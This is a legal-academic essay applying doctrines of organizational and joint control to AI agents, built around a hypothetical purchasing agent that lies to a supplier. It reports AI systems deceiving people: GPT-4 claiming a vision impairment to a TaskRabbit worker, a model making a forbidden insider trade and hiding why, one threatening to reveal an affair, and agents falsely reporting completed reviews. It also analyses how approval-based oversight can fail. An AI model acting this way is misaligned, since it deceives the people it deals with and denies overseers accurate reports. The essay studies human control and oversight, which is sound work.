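In the case against the Congolese militia leaders Katanga and Ngudjolo, the International Criminal Court (ICC) stayed closer to Roxin. In its 2008 decision, the court named three elements: control over the organization, an organized and hierarchical apparatus of power, and almost automatic compliance with orders. The executor may be fully responsible. The court did not include detachment from the law as an element. The main attribute of such an organization, according to ICC (2008), is a mechanism that allows its highest authorities to "ensure automatic compliance with their orders". A large supply of fighters can provide such a mechanism, and the judges thought violent training could too, for example when a militia abducts children and teaches them to kill. They combined this form of control with joint control by several leaders, which they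 took from the earlier Lubanga case.

The judges confirmed the charges on this basis, but at that stage the prosecution only had to show substantial grounds to believe them. Katanga had a commander's title and armed followers, but in 2014 the trial judges did not find it proved that his militia had been such an apparatus at the time of the attack, or that he had controlled it in the required way. They convicted him only as an accessory.

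### Objections to organizational control

Defenders of the responsibility principle reject organizational control because the executors are fully responsible. Some would treat the leaders as instigators, others as joint perpetrators. Orozco López finds weaknesses in both solutions. Joint perpetration normally requires a shared decision between equals, whereas leaders give orders to subordinates. If instigation is understood loosely, the leaders seem marginal. Still, he considers both a better starting point than indirect perpetration. In his view, organizational control blurs the boundary between indirect perpetration and instigation, and it offers no basis for holding leaders more responsible than the people who carry out their orders.

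His second objection is less important for a definition of control. A test for AI agents need not rank the manager's responsibility against the agent's, because the agent has none. But the boundary with instigation matters a good deal, because the test is meant to distinguish someone who controls an act from someone who merely prompts it.

Orozco López also argues that the BGH has no substantive basis for its formula, and has therefore applied it to very different cases and confused most of the forms of participation. Teichmann mentions a related criticism, that courts may use organizational control to make up for missing evidence. These criticisms seem fair, because almost every office has regular processes, and a person who triggers one may have very little say in the result. For example, an applicant who submits a form to a public authority does not control its decision.

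The border case raises a further doubt about replaceability. If the two guards had deliberately missed the young man on the ladder, he might have been over the wall before anyone could take their place. Posting another guard the next night would not have stopped his escape. Replaceability made it very likely that most escapes would fail, but it did not guarantee that a guard would fire any particular shot. For that, the leaders depended more on the guards' readiness to shoot, which they had encouraged with praise and the threat of consequences.

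### Applying the conditions to many copies of an agent

Suppose the hospital belongs to a group that runs fifty copies of the same purchasing agent, and the manager tells all of them to obtain the scarce medicine by Friday. Roxin did not write about such a case, so the following analysis is an inference from his conditions.

The manager has something like power of command, because the agents treat what she tells them as instructions. Her power is less clear if she instructs only one agent, which then assigns tasks to the other forty-nine. In Roxin's chain of command, every link is a human being who can also be a perpetrator. Here the agent in the middle may add its own orders, such as telling the others to stress how urgent the matter is. Unless the manager reads those orders or has settled their content in advance, nobody who can be held responsible has decided on them.

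An organization does not need to be detached from the law for someone to control a lawful act through it. An ordinary purchase, for example, meets no resistance that the hospital manager would have to overcome. For an unlawful order, the equivalent of asking about detachment is asking whether anything in the system would resist. The vendor may have trained the agent to refuse such orders, or the software may block them. An agent without these safeguards resembles a member of a detached apparatus because it carries out unlawful orders as readily as lawful ones.

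Heightened readiness seems easy to find in AI agents, since vendors train them to complete tasks. But readiness to reach a goal is different from readiness to follow orders about how to reach it. The purchasing agent lied to the supplier because it pursued the medicine so persistently. A more eager agent might have been more likely both to make the purchase and to lie. To have control, the manager needs an agent that obeys her limits as reliably as it pursues her goals, and the hospital would have to test the two separately.

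### A calculation about replaceability

Replacing an executor increases control only if the replacement might behave differently. Copies of an agent appear perfectly replaceable because the hospital can start another within seconds if one stops working, without recruiting or training anybody. This ease of replacement does not by itself increase control. The following invented numbers illustrate this.

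A commander has five people who could carry out an order and asks them one after another until someone agrees. Each refuses with probability 0.1, and their decisions are independent. The order fails only if all five refuse:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

So one order in 100,000 fails, compared with one in ten if there were a single executor. The commander is nearly certain to succeed, although no individual executor is particularly obedient.

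Now suppose the five executors are copies of one AI agent that always refuse together. The order fails whenever the first copy refuses, which happens with probability 0.1, so the four spare copies don't make the order more likely to be carried out.

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose that in one case out of a hundred, something about the order makes all five copies refuse. In the other cases the copies refuse independently, and each copy's overall probability of refusal is still 0.1. The order then fails with a probability of about 0.01, a thousand times the probability for five independent people. Adding a hundred more copies would hardly make failure less likely. Even a small tendency to refuse together removes most of the benefit of having replacements.

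Human executors are not completely independent of one another either. Soldiers with the same training who hear the same news may all refuse orders on the same day, as in a mutiny. But they differ in upbringing, courage, ambition and conscience, so leaders can look for someone more willing. A manager does not get that choice by starting another copy of the same agent.

### Replacing an agent that deviates

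With AI agents, the manager often has less reason to worry that an agent will refuse a task than that it will do the task in a way she did not want. Suppose each of five human clerks would invent an emergency with probability 0.1 when a supplier hesitates, again independently. If the manager catches one lying and gives the task to another, the second clerk will be honest with probability 0.9. But if a copy of the agent lies because its model tends to do so when a supplier hesitates and a deadline is near, an identical copy with the same instruction will probably lie too.

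Having many executors can make deviation more likely. Although one willing executor is enough to carry out an order, each additional one might lie to a supplier. If all five clerks write to hesitant suppliers, the probability that at least one of them lies is about 41%. With five copies that always behave alike, the probability stays at 10%, but if one lies, they all do. The hospital may prefer the clerks' scattered lies, which it can correct one by one, to having every supplier deceived on the same day.

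Copies of one model can behave differently because their output is partly random and their situations differ. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, the same model sometimes read every file and sometimes falsely claimed to have done so. A second run may therefore do better, but it has the same tendencies, and the manager may not be able to tell whether it has improved on the first. If she restarts the agent until a copy reports a complete review, she may end up with one whose report is false.

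Replaceability mostly helps a leader decide whether an act happens, not how it happens. If one guard drops out, another takes his place, but the replacement may shoot sooner, aim differently or let someone go. Leaders use precise orders, training and supervision to influence how their subordinates act. The same is true of the purchasing agents, except that replaceability helps less even in deciding whether the act happens.

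To regain control after a lie, the manager would have to change something that all the copies share. She could alter their instructions, use a different model or require approval for their messages. A different model may help most if it comes from another vendor, although two models trained on similar material can have the same fault. Copies can be corrected faster than soldiers because a corrected instruction reaches all fifty at once, whereas a commander has to retrain each soldier. A shared change can also spread a new fault to all the copies just as quickly.

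### Control of the structure

García Alfaraz considers extending organizational control to what she calls a technological organization. She accepts that Roxin's idea presupposes effective and predictable control over the means that produce the result, which autonomous weapons make difficult. She therefore proposes to define control as control over the structure that enables and supervises the system, including design, oversight and risk management, but not over each decision the system makes. Her aim is to prevent harm, and she thinks the idea could support the responsibility of institutions as well as individuals. However, she concludes that every approach she examines, including this one, conflicts in some way with basic principles of criminal law.

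Teichmann rejects this kind of extension. He argues that organizational control, if the law recognizes it at all, applies only to organizations of human beings. In his view, a program's regularity does not make it an organization, and equating the two makes an already disputed concept meaningless. He considers ransomware groups a borderline case, since interchangeable people carry out the attacks while a central group holds the decryption keys and distributes the money. He is cautious even about these groups, because many participants only buy standard services, such as hosting or the use of a botnet, and may lack the mutual commitment that joint responsibility requires.

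The calculation gives a factual reason to agree with Teichmann on this point, in addition to his legal ones. An organization of people can make success almost certain even though each member might refuse. If fifty copies of a program fail together, they are only about as dependable as one copy, though that may be extremely dependable. A script that sends the same approved order to fifty suppliers gives its user more control than most commanders have over their troops. The user has that control because the content of the order is settled and the script is reliable, and would have it with a single copy too.

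García Alfaraz is right, however, that people can control an act through decisions about a structure. The members of the National Defence Council decided that a mine would fire at anyone who set it off, without choosing which refugees would die. Once soldiers had installed the mine, nobody had to make a further decision. The council's control over the structure amounted to control over those deaths because the structure left so little undecided. Guards had more choice, and the council relied on orders and rewards to narrow it.

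A structure that gives an AI agent a goal, a budget and an email account leaves much of what the agent does undecided. The manager who sets it up controls what the structure fixes, such as the most that any copy can spend, but not what a copy tells a supplier. If García Alfaraz's idea defined control over each act, the hospital would count as controlling the lie merely because it had built the system that told it. The idea works better as a description of control over risks, such as the risk the hospital creates by letting the copies write to suppliers at all.

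People who control a structure also have to learn what happens in it. Czisnik observes that a hierarchy can avoid drifting away from the law only if its leaders receive information from below as well as giving orders. Otherwise they cannot judge the consequences of those orders. She quotes the criminologist Herbert Jäger, who found it especially dangerous that people's inhibitions weaken as their influence over a crime grows, because a signature or the push of a button is enough to set the crime in motion. The council at least received reports about the injured, whereas a manager who sends one sentence to fifty agents and reads fifty summaries on Friday may know less about the effects of her order.

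Under the BGH's formula, knowledge of a regular process can count against the person who triggers it. A manager who relies on her agents' tendency to invent emergencies uses such a process to deceive suppliers, even if she has not chosen the particular supplier or lie.

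## Control through the power to block an act

People can control an act together without any of them commanding or deceiving the others. Suppose two burglars agree to rob a jeweller, and both know the whole plan. One can switch off the alarm but cannot open a safe, while the other can open the safe but knows nothing about alarms. German law treats each as a perpetrator of the entire theft, because the plan fails if either stays at home. This is functional control, in which several people share control under a common plan and each could frustrate the act by withholding an essential contribution.

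Requiring a human to approve an AI agent's actions appears to give the human this kind of control. If the hospital's purchasing agent cannot email a supplier until the manager approves the message, the manager can stop the message by doing nothing.

### The Lubanga case

The International Criminal Court adopted joint control in its case against Thomas Lubanga, who led an armed movement in the Ituri district of Congo that recruited children. In January 2007 the pre-trial judges confirmed the charges against him. Fulford (2012), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Adrian Fulford*, lists the five elements they required:

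- an agreement or common plan between at least two people;
- a coordinated, essential contribution by each of them;
- the state of mind that the crime itself requires;
- a shared awareness that carrying out the plan may lead to the crime, and acceptance of that result;
- awareness of the facts that allow the person to control the crime jointly.

The judges called a contribution "essential" if the crime would have failed without it. A later chamber explained, in a decision that the Case Matrix Network quotes, that the last element requires each suspect to know that their role is essential and that they can frustrate the plan by refusing to do their part. On this view, a manager whose refusal would stop the agent's messages still lacks joint control if she believes that the agent will send them whatever she clicks.

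In March 2012 the trial judges convicted Lubanga of conscripting and enlisting children under fifteen and using them in combat. The majority required a common plan that would lead to a crime if implemented, and an essential contribution to that plan, according to a passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *Lubanga Decision Roundtable* (2012). The International Criminal Court's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2012) adds that the accused must have known his contribution was essential. The judgment also tightened the 2007 test, under which even a low risk of the crime could be enough if the suspect had clearly accepted that risk.

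Lubanga appealed, arguing that only direct, personal participation in the crimes could count as an essential contribution. A majority of the appeal judges rejected this argument. Like the International Criminal Court's 2008 decision against the by-hand test, the court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Thomas Lubanga Dyilo against his conviction* (2014) relies on the fact that the statute covers crimes committed through another person. The judges asked instead whether the accused controlled the crime through an essential contribution "and the resulting power to frustrate its commission". They added that they were using national legal systems to help interpret the statute, not applying a German doctrine as law.

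The evidence about Lubanga's day-to-day control of military affairs was contradictory. The trial judges thought this did not matter, because the leader of a large force has to delegate routine decisions. They considered his role essential based on several factors together, including his help in planning operations and his logistical support. His contribution therefore had to be essential to the plan as a whole, but not to the recruitment of each child.

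That may be right for a criminal conviction, but it is too broad for a test that looks at one act at a time. The hospital manager's approval of the budget is essential to everything the purchasing agent buys. If that were enough, she would control the agent's lie to the supplier because the agent could not have bought the medicine without money. Her approval gives her control over the lie only if it covers the message containing the lie.

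### Fulford's objection

Adrian Fulford, the presiding judge at Lubanga's trial, agreed to apply the majority's test because the parties had conducted the whole trial on that basis, but he explained in a separate opinion why he thought it was wrong. Under the statute, a person can commit a crime "jointly with another". Fulford read these words as requiring coordination between at least two people and a causal link between the accused's contribution and the crime, but not an essential contribution. He also argued that Germany needs a sharp boundary between perpetrators and helpers because the range of punishment there depends on it, which is not the case at the International Criminal Court.

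His most relevant objection here is that the test requires judges to imagine what would have happened without the accused. Many people take part in war crimes, several of them in controlling roles, so the consequences of removing one person are largely "a matter of guesswork". It is especially hard to say whether the crime would have happened anyway.

Fulford notes that Roxin himself acknowledged that one cannot determine after a crime whether it would have failed without a particular contribution. He therefore asked whether the contribution was of substantial importance, and left judges to decide from the facts whether the participants depended on one another. But Roxin also wrote that each joint perpetrator must be able to obstruct the crime, so he did not abandon the idea of blocking power entirely.

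Other lawyers share Fulford's doubts. A contributor to the Opinio Juris roundtable and the German scholar Thomas Weigend had already criticized the hypothetical reasoning. *Divided Minds in the Lubanga Trial Judgment* (Yanev and Kooijmans, 2013) develops Fulford's case against joint control. Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert also rejected the control theory in her opinion in the Ngudjolo case (International Criminal Court, 2012).

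The objection is weaker for AI agents because their behavior can be tested. A court can only imagine how a war would have gone without one of its leaders, but a hospital can run the same agent a hundred times on a simulated purchase, refuse its message each time and record what it does next. If the software really prevents the agent from sending anything without approval, the message will not go out in any of the runs.

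But stopping one message may not stop the lie. If the approval rule covers only email, the agent might put the same false story into a form on the supplier's website. It might also ask a pharmacist who has permission to approve messages. If both the manager and the pharmacist must approve a message, each can block it, but if either one's approval is enough, neither is essential. Letting any one of ten employees approve an agent's actions therefore takes away each employee's power to stop an action alone, even though the company may think it has increased human control.

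### Before the act or during it

Scholars disagree about whether an essential contribution must be made while the crime is being carried out. Roxin thought it must. Luzón Peña and Díaz y García Conlledo, in *Determinación objetiva y positiva del hecho y realización típica*, criticize his account of joint perpetration, including this requirement. The appeal judges in Lubanga's case held that a contribution at the planning stage can be enough, depending on the circumstances. They reasoned that a person can make up for being absent when the crime is carried out if an essential earlier contribution gave that person control over it.

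Suppose a third burglar plans the robbery of the jeweller, gives the others a floor plan and a timetable, and stays at home. Roxin's requirement makes sense because the planner has nothing left to withhold once the others have the floor plan, and they can go ahead or give up as they please. But the planner may have settled every detail, including the victim, the hour and the route through the building. It would be odd to call him a mere helper while treating someone who only followed his timetable as a perpetrator.

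The wording of the appeal judgment obscures the fact that the power to frustrate a crime can be lost. A planner can frustrate the crime by withholding the plan, but only until he hands it over. A court looking back can say that he once had this power, but anyone assessing whether a human controls an AI agent now has to ask whether the human still has it.

The threshold derived earlier from cases of command can resolve the dispute for AI agents. It requires a human either to settle the important features of an act in advance or to be able to settle them before the act takes effect. If the manager approves the exact text of an email on Monday and the agent reliably sends that text on Wednesday, she needs no further power to block it. But if on Monday she only answers "yes" when the agent asks whether it may contact suppliers, she gives her approval before the lie has been composed. Her approval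 was essential, since the agent could not have started without it, but she has no control over what the agent then writes.

### Approving an agent's actions

Functional control fits an approval rule because the manager's power to stop the message comes from withholding her own contribution. Many people can stop an act without contributing to it. A police officer passing the jeweller's shop could stop the burglars, but does not share control of the burglary. Similarly, the company that hosts the purchasing agent could stop the message, but does not share control of sending it.

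This also distinguishes an approval rule from a stop button. If the manager falls asleep at her desk, an agent that needs her approval sends nothing, while an agent with a stop button continues until somebody presses it. The stop button gives her control only if she notices the lie in time, so approval is safer for a message that nobody can take back.

The requirement of a common plan fits AI agents less well. According to Fulford, it requires "a sufficient meeting of minds", and the 2007 decision required the participants to share an awareness of the risk and accept it. An agent can write a plan and the manager can click "accept", but this does not make the agent a party to a legal agreement. The burglar at the alarm can count on his partner partly because the partner has made a promise and will share the loot. The manager instead has to rely on tests of how closely the agent follows plans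 she has accepted.

A definition of control doesn't need an agreement if something else determines which acts fall within the plan. Among burglars, the common plan determines which acts they share and which are one burglar's excess. A written plan attached to the manager's approval can do the same for an agent. If the plan lists three suppliers and the agent writes to a fourth, the agent has exceeded it, whether or not the agent agreed to it.

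Humans can still agree with one another about what an agent should do. If the manager and the chief pharmacist decide together to buy the medicine and must both approve each message, they share control of the messages much as the burglars share control of the theft. Joint control of an act that others carry out, as in the Katanga case, is legally controversial, and a judge of the International Criminal Court later called it "an unnecessary importation" with no basis in the statute.

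The vendor and the manager, by contrast, may each be able to stop the purchasing agent, the vendor with a filter and the manager by refusing approval. But they have no common plan for this purchase and may not know of each other's decisions, so they have separate powers to block rather than shared control. Adding these powers together would be risky, because the vendor may assume that the manager reads the messages while she assumes that the filter catches lies.

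Blocking an act also does not determine what the agent does instead. If the manager reads the message about dying patients and refuses it, the agent might write an honest request, offer three times the usual price or turn to a supplier with a poor safety record. If she must also approve the next step, she can refuse that too, but she is still choosing among the agent's proposals. By Thursday evening she may accept a bad one because the hospital needs the medicine on Friday.

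A person who reads, understands and approves an agent's message decides both that it will be sent and what it will say, even though the agent drafted it. Refusing only stops the message, so to have the same control she must also be able to change it or tell the agent what to do next.

### Formal and effective blocking power

A person has formal blocking power if the act cannot go ahead without their approval. They have effective blocking power if they would also notice a reason to stop the act and then stop it. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 requests from an agent, of which 10 are harmful. She stops 6 of the harmful requests and approves everything else.

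Her formal power covers all 1,000 requests, since none could go ahead without her. Her effective power is much smaller, because she stopped only 6 of the 10 requests (60%) that she had reason to stop. Her review made the agent considerably safer by reducing the share of harmful requests from 1% to about 0.4%, but 4 of the 994 requests she approved were harmful and went ahead.

One cannot tell from her approval rate how effective she is. The table compares her with three other reviewers who see the same requests:

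| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 100% |
| Stops six harmless requests by mistake | 0 of 10 | 6 of 990 | 99.4% |
| The reviewer in the example | 6 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99.4% |
| Makes no mistakes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99% |

The reviewer who stops only harmless requests has the same approval rate as the one who stops most of the harmful ones. Even a perfect reviewer approves 99% of the requests, so a company cannot tell from a high approval rate or a few refusals whether its staff are careful. To find out, it would have to insert requests it knows to be harmful and count how many the reviewer stops. The experiments on reviewers found that people often miss faults in an agent's work even when they look for them, so 60% is not an especially pessimistic assumption.

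Requiring a second reviewer's approval as well helps if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently misses 4 in 10 harmful requests, an average of 1.6 in 10 will get past both. If the same well-written lies deceive both reviewers, 4 in 10 will still get through.

A lack of time also limits the reviewer's effective power. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 requests take 8 hours and 20 minutes, more than a full working day. At three seconds each they take 50 minutes, but she can hardly check a claim about patients in three seconds. Suppose the hospital instead lets the agent carry out 900 routine requests automatically and shows her the other 100. She can then spend five minutes on each in the same total time. She gives up formal power over the 900 but may gain effective power over the 100. This is a good exchange if the harmful requests are among those she sees, but a very bad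 one if the agent's lies make harmful requests look routine, because those would be carried out without her review.

### Figures from software development

Software companies already face this problem on a large scale. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% by the time the article was published. Human developers review this code and have the formal power to block it, but the percentages do not measure how often they refuse a change or how many faults they miss.

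Reviewers seem to be struggling to keep up. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, writes that agents sped up her team's coding so much that the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. She had worked for days on one large feature, and her request to add it to the shared code was enormous. A colleague can refuse such a request with one click, but finding a good reason to refuse it takes far longer.

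Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), AI was making 91.3% of the company's code changes by September, but only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add a set of changes to the shared code) counted as fully autonomous, meaning that a human had given instructions in fewer than three rounds. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI over several rounds or rewrote core parts.

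The figure is good evidence that DeepMind's developers usually influence an agent's work while it is under way, rather than just starting the agent and accepting the result. This can give them more control than the power to refuse the finished code. The figure also shows that people can steer work without writing it, since AI wrote most of the code and humans still steered most of the merge requests.

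The 88% figure is based on counting rounds of instruction, so it does not show that humans controlled that share of the changes. A developer can give many instructions without settling what matters. The hospital manager might correct the price, the delivery address and the greeting in the agent's email and still overlook the lie. The count also does not establish that the human contribution was essential in the sense of the Lubanga decisions, because an agent that received three rounds of instruction might have produced the same code after one.

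For the same reason, the other 12% may still have been under human control. A developer may have settled every important feature in a single detailed instruction, or read the finished code carefully before accepting it. To find out, one would have to check what the developer decided in each merge request and whether they could still have stopped it when they understood what it would do.

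## When an AI steers deceived people

The hospital's purchasing agent booked a courier, who collected the medicine unaware that the agent had lied to the supplier. Whether or not the manager controlled the agent, the agent's relation to the courier resembles the doctor's relation to the nurse with the syringe. The agent had the plan and the decisive fact, and the courier carried out a step without knowing its purpose.

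If greater knowledge can give a person control over what someone else does, it may also give an AI agent that control. This matters for meaningful human control because people tend to assume that an act is under human control as long as a human performs or approves it.

### Tests of deception

The two best-known tests date from 2023 and used GPT-4, which newer models have long overtaken. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 describes one of them, run by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and asked a worker on the errand platform TaskRabbit to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not a robot and that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

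The testers had told GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal what it was and should invent an excuse. They had also helped it a good deal, for example by operating websites for it. The test is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could have arranged all this alone, but better evidence that it would lie to a stranger who might refuse to help if told the truth.

Later that year Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio. Caballero Wilson and López Herbert recount the test in *¿A quién debe atribuirse la responsabilidad penal por operaciones de insider trading*, an analysis of Spanish criminal law. The model received confidential information about a coming merger. It recognized that it was not allowed to trade on this information but did so anyway because the simulated company's survival seemed to depend on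 it. It then told its simulated manager that market signs had prompted the purchase. Every version of GPT-4 in the test made the forbidden trade in more than 75% of runs, and the rates of concealment were similarly high.

Later tests found similar conduct in other models. Apollo Research reported in December 2024 that five of six newer models had pursued a goal by covert or deceptive means in at least one of its scenarios. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair. This conduct is closer to the robber's threat against the bank clerk than to the doctor's deception of the nurse.

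Training can make such conduct rarer. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that training had reduced one model's covert actions from 13% of test cases to 0.4%, although the model had also become more likely to notice that it was being tested. But the problem has not gone away, since the agents that falsely claimed complete reviews in the tests by Smyth and colleagues were 2026 models.

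### Agents that hire people

Outside tests, there is good evidence that AI agents can hire people, but much less evidence that they deceive the people they hire. On the website RentAHuman, AI agents can offer people money for tasks in the physical world, such as inspecting a shop front, collecting a package or documenting an event. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries, but that figure counts people who have offered their services, not completed jobs. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) calls the platform's success symbolic for now.

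Many of the tasks seem to be jokes or publicity. A photograph with Pérez Colomé's article shows a man in Budapest holding a sign that says an AI hired him. Krook quotes a post from February 2026 in which an agent looks for someone to hand "my human David" a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. He also reports that the platform's funding is unclear and that some users call it a scam.

The agent in Barcelona openly said it was acting for a human, so nobody was deceived about that. An agent can also hire people through an ordinary platform such as Fiverr or Upwork, where a worker may never learn that the client is an AI. The agent needs only a login and a means of payment from its user. Krook argues that agents can therefore cause physical crimes before advanced robots exist, but he gives no example of an agent tricking a hired worker into one.

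He does discuss two real cases, but they differ from the reverse case. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who had told a chatbot on the Replika app that he meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II, went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow. The chatbot had called his plan wise and assured him that he could carry it out. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, the judge accepted that this had influenced a vulnerable man, but noted that he had wanted to kill before those conversations. The chatbot encouraged Chail, but it had no decisive fact that he lacked, because he knew what he was planning to do and to whom.

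In the other case, people deceived an AI. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in cyberattacks on about thirty organizations, a few of which succeeded. The attackers claimed to be a security firm testing defences, and divided the work into parts that looked harmless. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but the humans were in the doctor's position and Claude was in the nurse's, so doing most of the work does not give an AI control, any more than it gives a human control.

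### What the hired person knows

A courier who is unaware of the deception is in the same position as the nurse. He knows that he is taking a box from one address to another, but not that it was released because of a lie. Like her, he is mistaken about the harm itself. The agent chose the supplier, the pick-up time and the destination. The courier could refuse to deliver the box at any moment, but he has no reason to.

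Krook imagines an agent that divides the preparations for an attack into five lawful errands, such as hiring storage space and buying tickets to an event, and gives each to a different worker. None of the five would know what their errand was for. But somebody still has to carry out the attack, and it is much harder to keep that person ignorant. An agent can probably steer people's preparations for many crimes in this way, but it can steer the crime itself only if the last step also looks harmless to the person who takes it, as the injection did to the nurse.

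A worker who suspects a crime has more control than the courier, and may also be responsible. In German law, someone who thinks it possible that they are committing a crime and accepts this usually acts with intent. Under the responsibility principle, as Hefendehl explains, a court can then punish the person behind them only as an instigator. If an AI agent is behind the worker, there may be no instigator to punish, and the worker may be the only person held responsible for the crime.

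The TaskRabbit worker asked whether his client was a machine. That was the fact that mattered most, because a CAPTCHA exists to keep machines out. A truthful answer would have let him decide whether to help a machine get past the CAPTCHA. When he believed the false answer, he was back in the position of the courier who knows nothing. A suspicious worker can stop the act, but only if he can check the agent's answer with someone else or is willing to refuse without proof.

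The supervisor in the trading test learned of the trade only after the model had made it, so she could not have blocked it. The false explanation also kept her from correcting the model before the next trade. Suppose instead that her firm requires approval in advance, and the model gives her the same false explanation. She knows which shares the model would buy, how many and at what price, and is wrong only about the reason for the trade.

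An error about a reason is usually the weakest kind, but in the trading case, buying the shares is lawful if market signals prompted the purchase and unlawful if confidential information did. The supervisor is therefore mistaken about the fact that makes the trade wrong. She controls whether the firm buys the shares, but not whether it trades on inside information. Whether an error concerns "only" a reason thus depends on what makes the act harmful or forbidden, and a report that hides that fact can deprive her of control even if every figure in it is correct.

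Caballero Wilson and López Herbert argue that punishing such a supervisor for failing to control the system would presume control that the test has shown he lacks. He cannot prevent an agent from getting around safeguards if he does not know that it can. In their view, punishing him would violate the principle in Article 5 of the Spanish code that there is no penalty without fault.

They also point out that a Spanish company can escape liability if an employee fraudulently evades an adequate compliance programme, and think it would be hard to deny the same excuse when an AI agent does so. This may be fair to a company that tested its agent properly. But excusing the company does not put anyone in control of the trade, and a second company that has read about the test could hardly claim not to know that agents do this.

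### When a decision is no longer one's own

Courts have examined most closely whether a decision was a person's own in cases where someone led another person to kill themselves or try to. Suicide is not an offence in Germany, and helping someone who has freely decided on it is generally not one either. But if the decision was not free, the other person may have committed homicide by using the victim as the instrument.

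In the 1983 Sirius case (BGHSt 32, 38), a man convinced a woman that she could reach a higher form of existence in a new body. Koch adds that he also persuaded her to insure her life in his favour, supposedly because she would need money in her new life. She survived, and the man was guilty of attempted murder as an indirect perpetrator. Koch attributes his control to his greater knowledge. The woman did not understand that she was about to end her life, because she expected to go on living as someone else. His deception therefore hid the harm itself from her, as the doctor's did from the nurse.

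The Berlin case is more difficult. In BGH (2025), the Federal Court of Justice upheld a three-year manslaughter sentence for a retired doctor who had assisted in the suicide of a 37-year-old woman with a manic-depressive illness. She knew that she would die and performed the final act herself, but the court still treated him as an indirect perpetrator.

They required, first of all, that the woman had not made a freely responsible decision. A decision is free in this sense if it corresponds to a will that the person has formed autonomously. To deny that it is free, a court has to find a defect in how the person formed that will. The Berlin court had found several:

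- Her acute depression prevented her from weighing the reasons realistically. She believed, for instance, that she had never been happy, although treatment had given her many good years.
- Her wish was neither lasting nor firm. She changed her mind repeatedly, even on the last day.
- The doctor made her a false promise that removed an important reason for her hesitation.

The judges stressed that a mental illness does not by itself make a decision unfree. The person's free will must be impaired at the time of the decision. The Berlin court had acquitted the doctor over an earlier attempt because it could not establish that the woman had lacked free will then.

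The helper must also have thought it at least possible that the decision was not free, and have accepted this. The doctor had noticed the woman's depression and discussed her wavering with her. Finally, the helper must have taken part as a perpetrator, which means "holding the events in his hands with a steering will", wording the judges took from their decision about the uncle and the eleven-year-old. If the decision is not free and the helper knows or accepts this, any steering influence can be enough, even though the other person performs the last act. The doctor had stayed in close contact with the woman, repeatedly confirmed that he was ready to help, and made contributions without which she could not have acted as she did.

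Scholars have proposed two ways to decide whether a person's choice to harm themselves is free. Under the first, the choice is not free if the law would excuse the person for harming somebody else in the same condition, for example because of a severe mental disorder or a threat. Under the second, the choice is free only if it would meet the stricter standards for valid consent, and a serious deception can invalidate consent. BGH (2025), decided in January, deals with both approaches. The judges in the Berlin ruling drew on both, considering conditions that remove criminal responsibility as well as conditions that make a request to die less than serious. BGH (2023), decided in October, also concerns emotional dependence. Erkens (2009) called the problem of defective will in self-harm unsolved, and courts still decide it by looking at all the circumstances of a case.

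A lie about a reason for acting may take away a vulnerable person's decision if it removes what was holding them back, but probably not in general. The two cases do not establish that every lie does so. In the Sirius case, the lie concealed that the woman would die. In the Berlin case, it concerned one reason among several, and the woman's illness and wavering also counted against a free decision. Koch, however, denies that the doctor who gives the husband a false diagnosis controls what the husband then does.

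Only some of these requirements depend on who exerts the influence. The woman's illness, her wavering and the effect of the false promise were facts about her, so her decision would have been no freer if an AI system had made the same promise. But the judges also required the doctor to have noticed her condition, accepted the risk and wanted to steer what happened. It is unclear what would correspond to these in an AI system.

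A less serious example is the supplier's release of its emergency stock. The employee knew what she was releasing and to which hospital, but she believed the lie that patients would otherwise die. The agent strongly influenced her decision but did not control it as fully as it controlled the courier's route. One could argue, as in Berlin, that the decision was no longer her own, because the lie removed her main reason for keeping the stock. But the Berlin judges demanded a particularly careful examination because life was at stake and death cannot be reversed, and a decision about stock does not call for the same protection.

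### Control without intent or guilt

According to the BGH, control has an objective element, steering influence on events, and a subjective element, the will to steer them. The perpetrator must also be someone whom the criminal law can address. An AI agent could have steering influence without meeting the other two requirements.

A person clearly does not need criminal capacity to steer an act in fact. Suppose a thirteen-year-old tells a neighbour that someone else's bicycle is his and that he has lost the key to the lock, and the neighbour cuts the lock for him. In Germany the boy is too young to be guilty of a crime, but he chose the bicycle and the moment, and he alone knew that the bicycle was not his. It would be strange to say that he did not control the taking just because no court can punish him.

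Intent is harder to leave out. If an outdated navigation device sends a driver onto a private road, she acts on false information, but the device is not steering her towards anything. It would display the same route whatever she said and whatever happened next. GPT-4, by contrast, had written that it needed an excuse, and its answer fitted the worker's question and served to keep him working on the puzzle. If he had asked something else, it would presumably have given a different answer for the same purpose.

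For a definition of control, this suggests asking whether the system selects and adapts what it tells people so that they do what its goal requires. If it does, it steers them in fact, whether or not it is conscious or has a mind that deserves blame. This test is an inference from the doctrine, and it deliberately replaces the will that the BGH requires with observable behavior.

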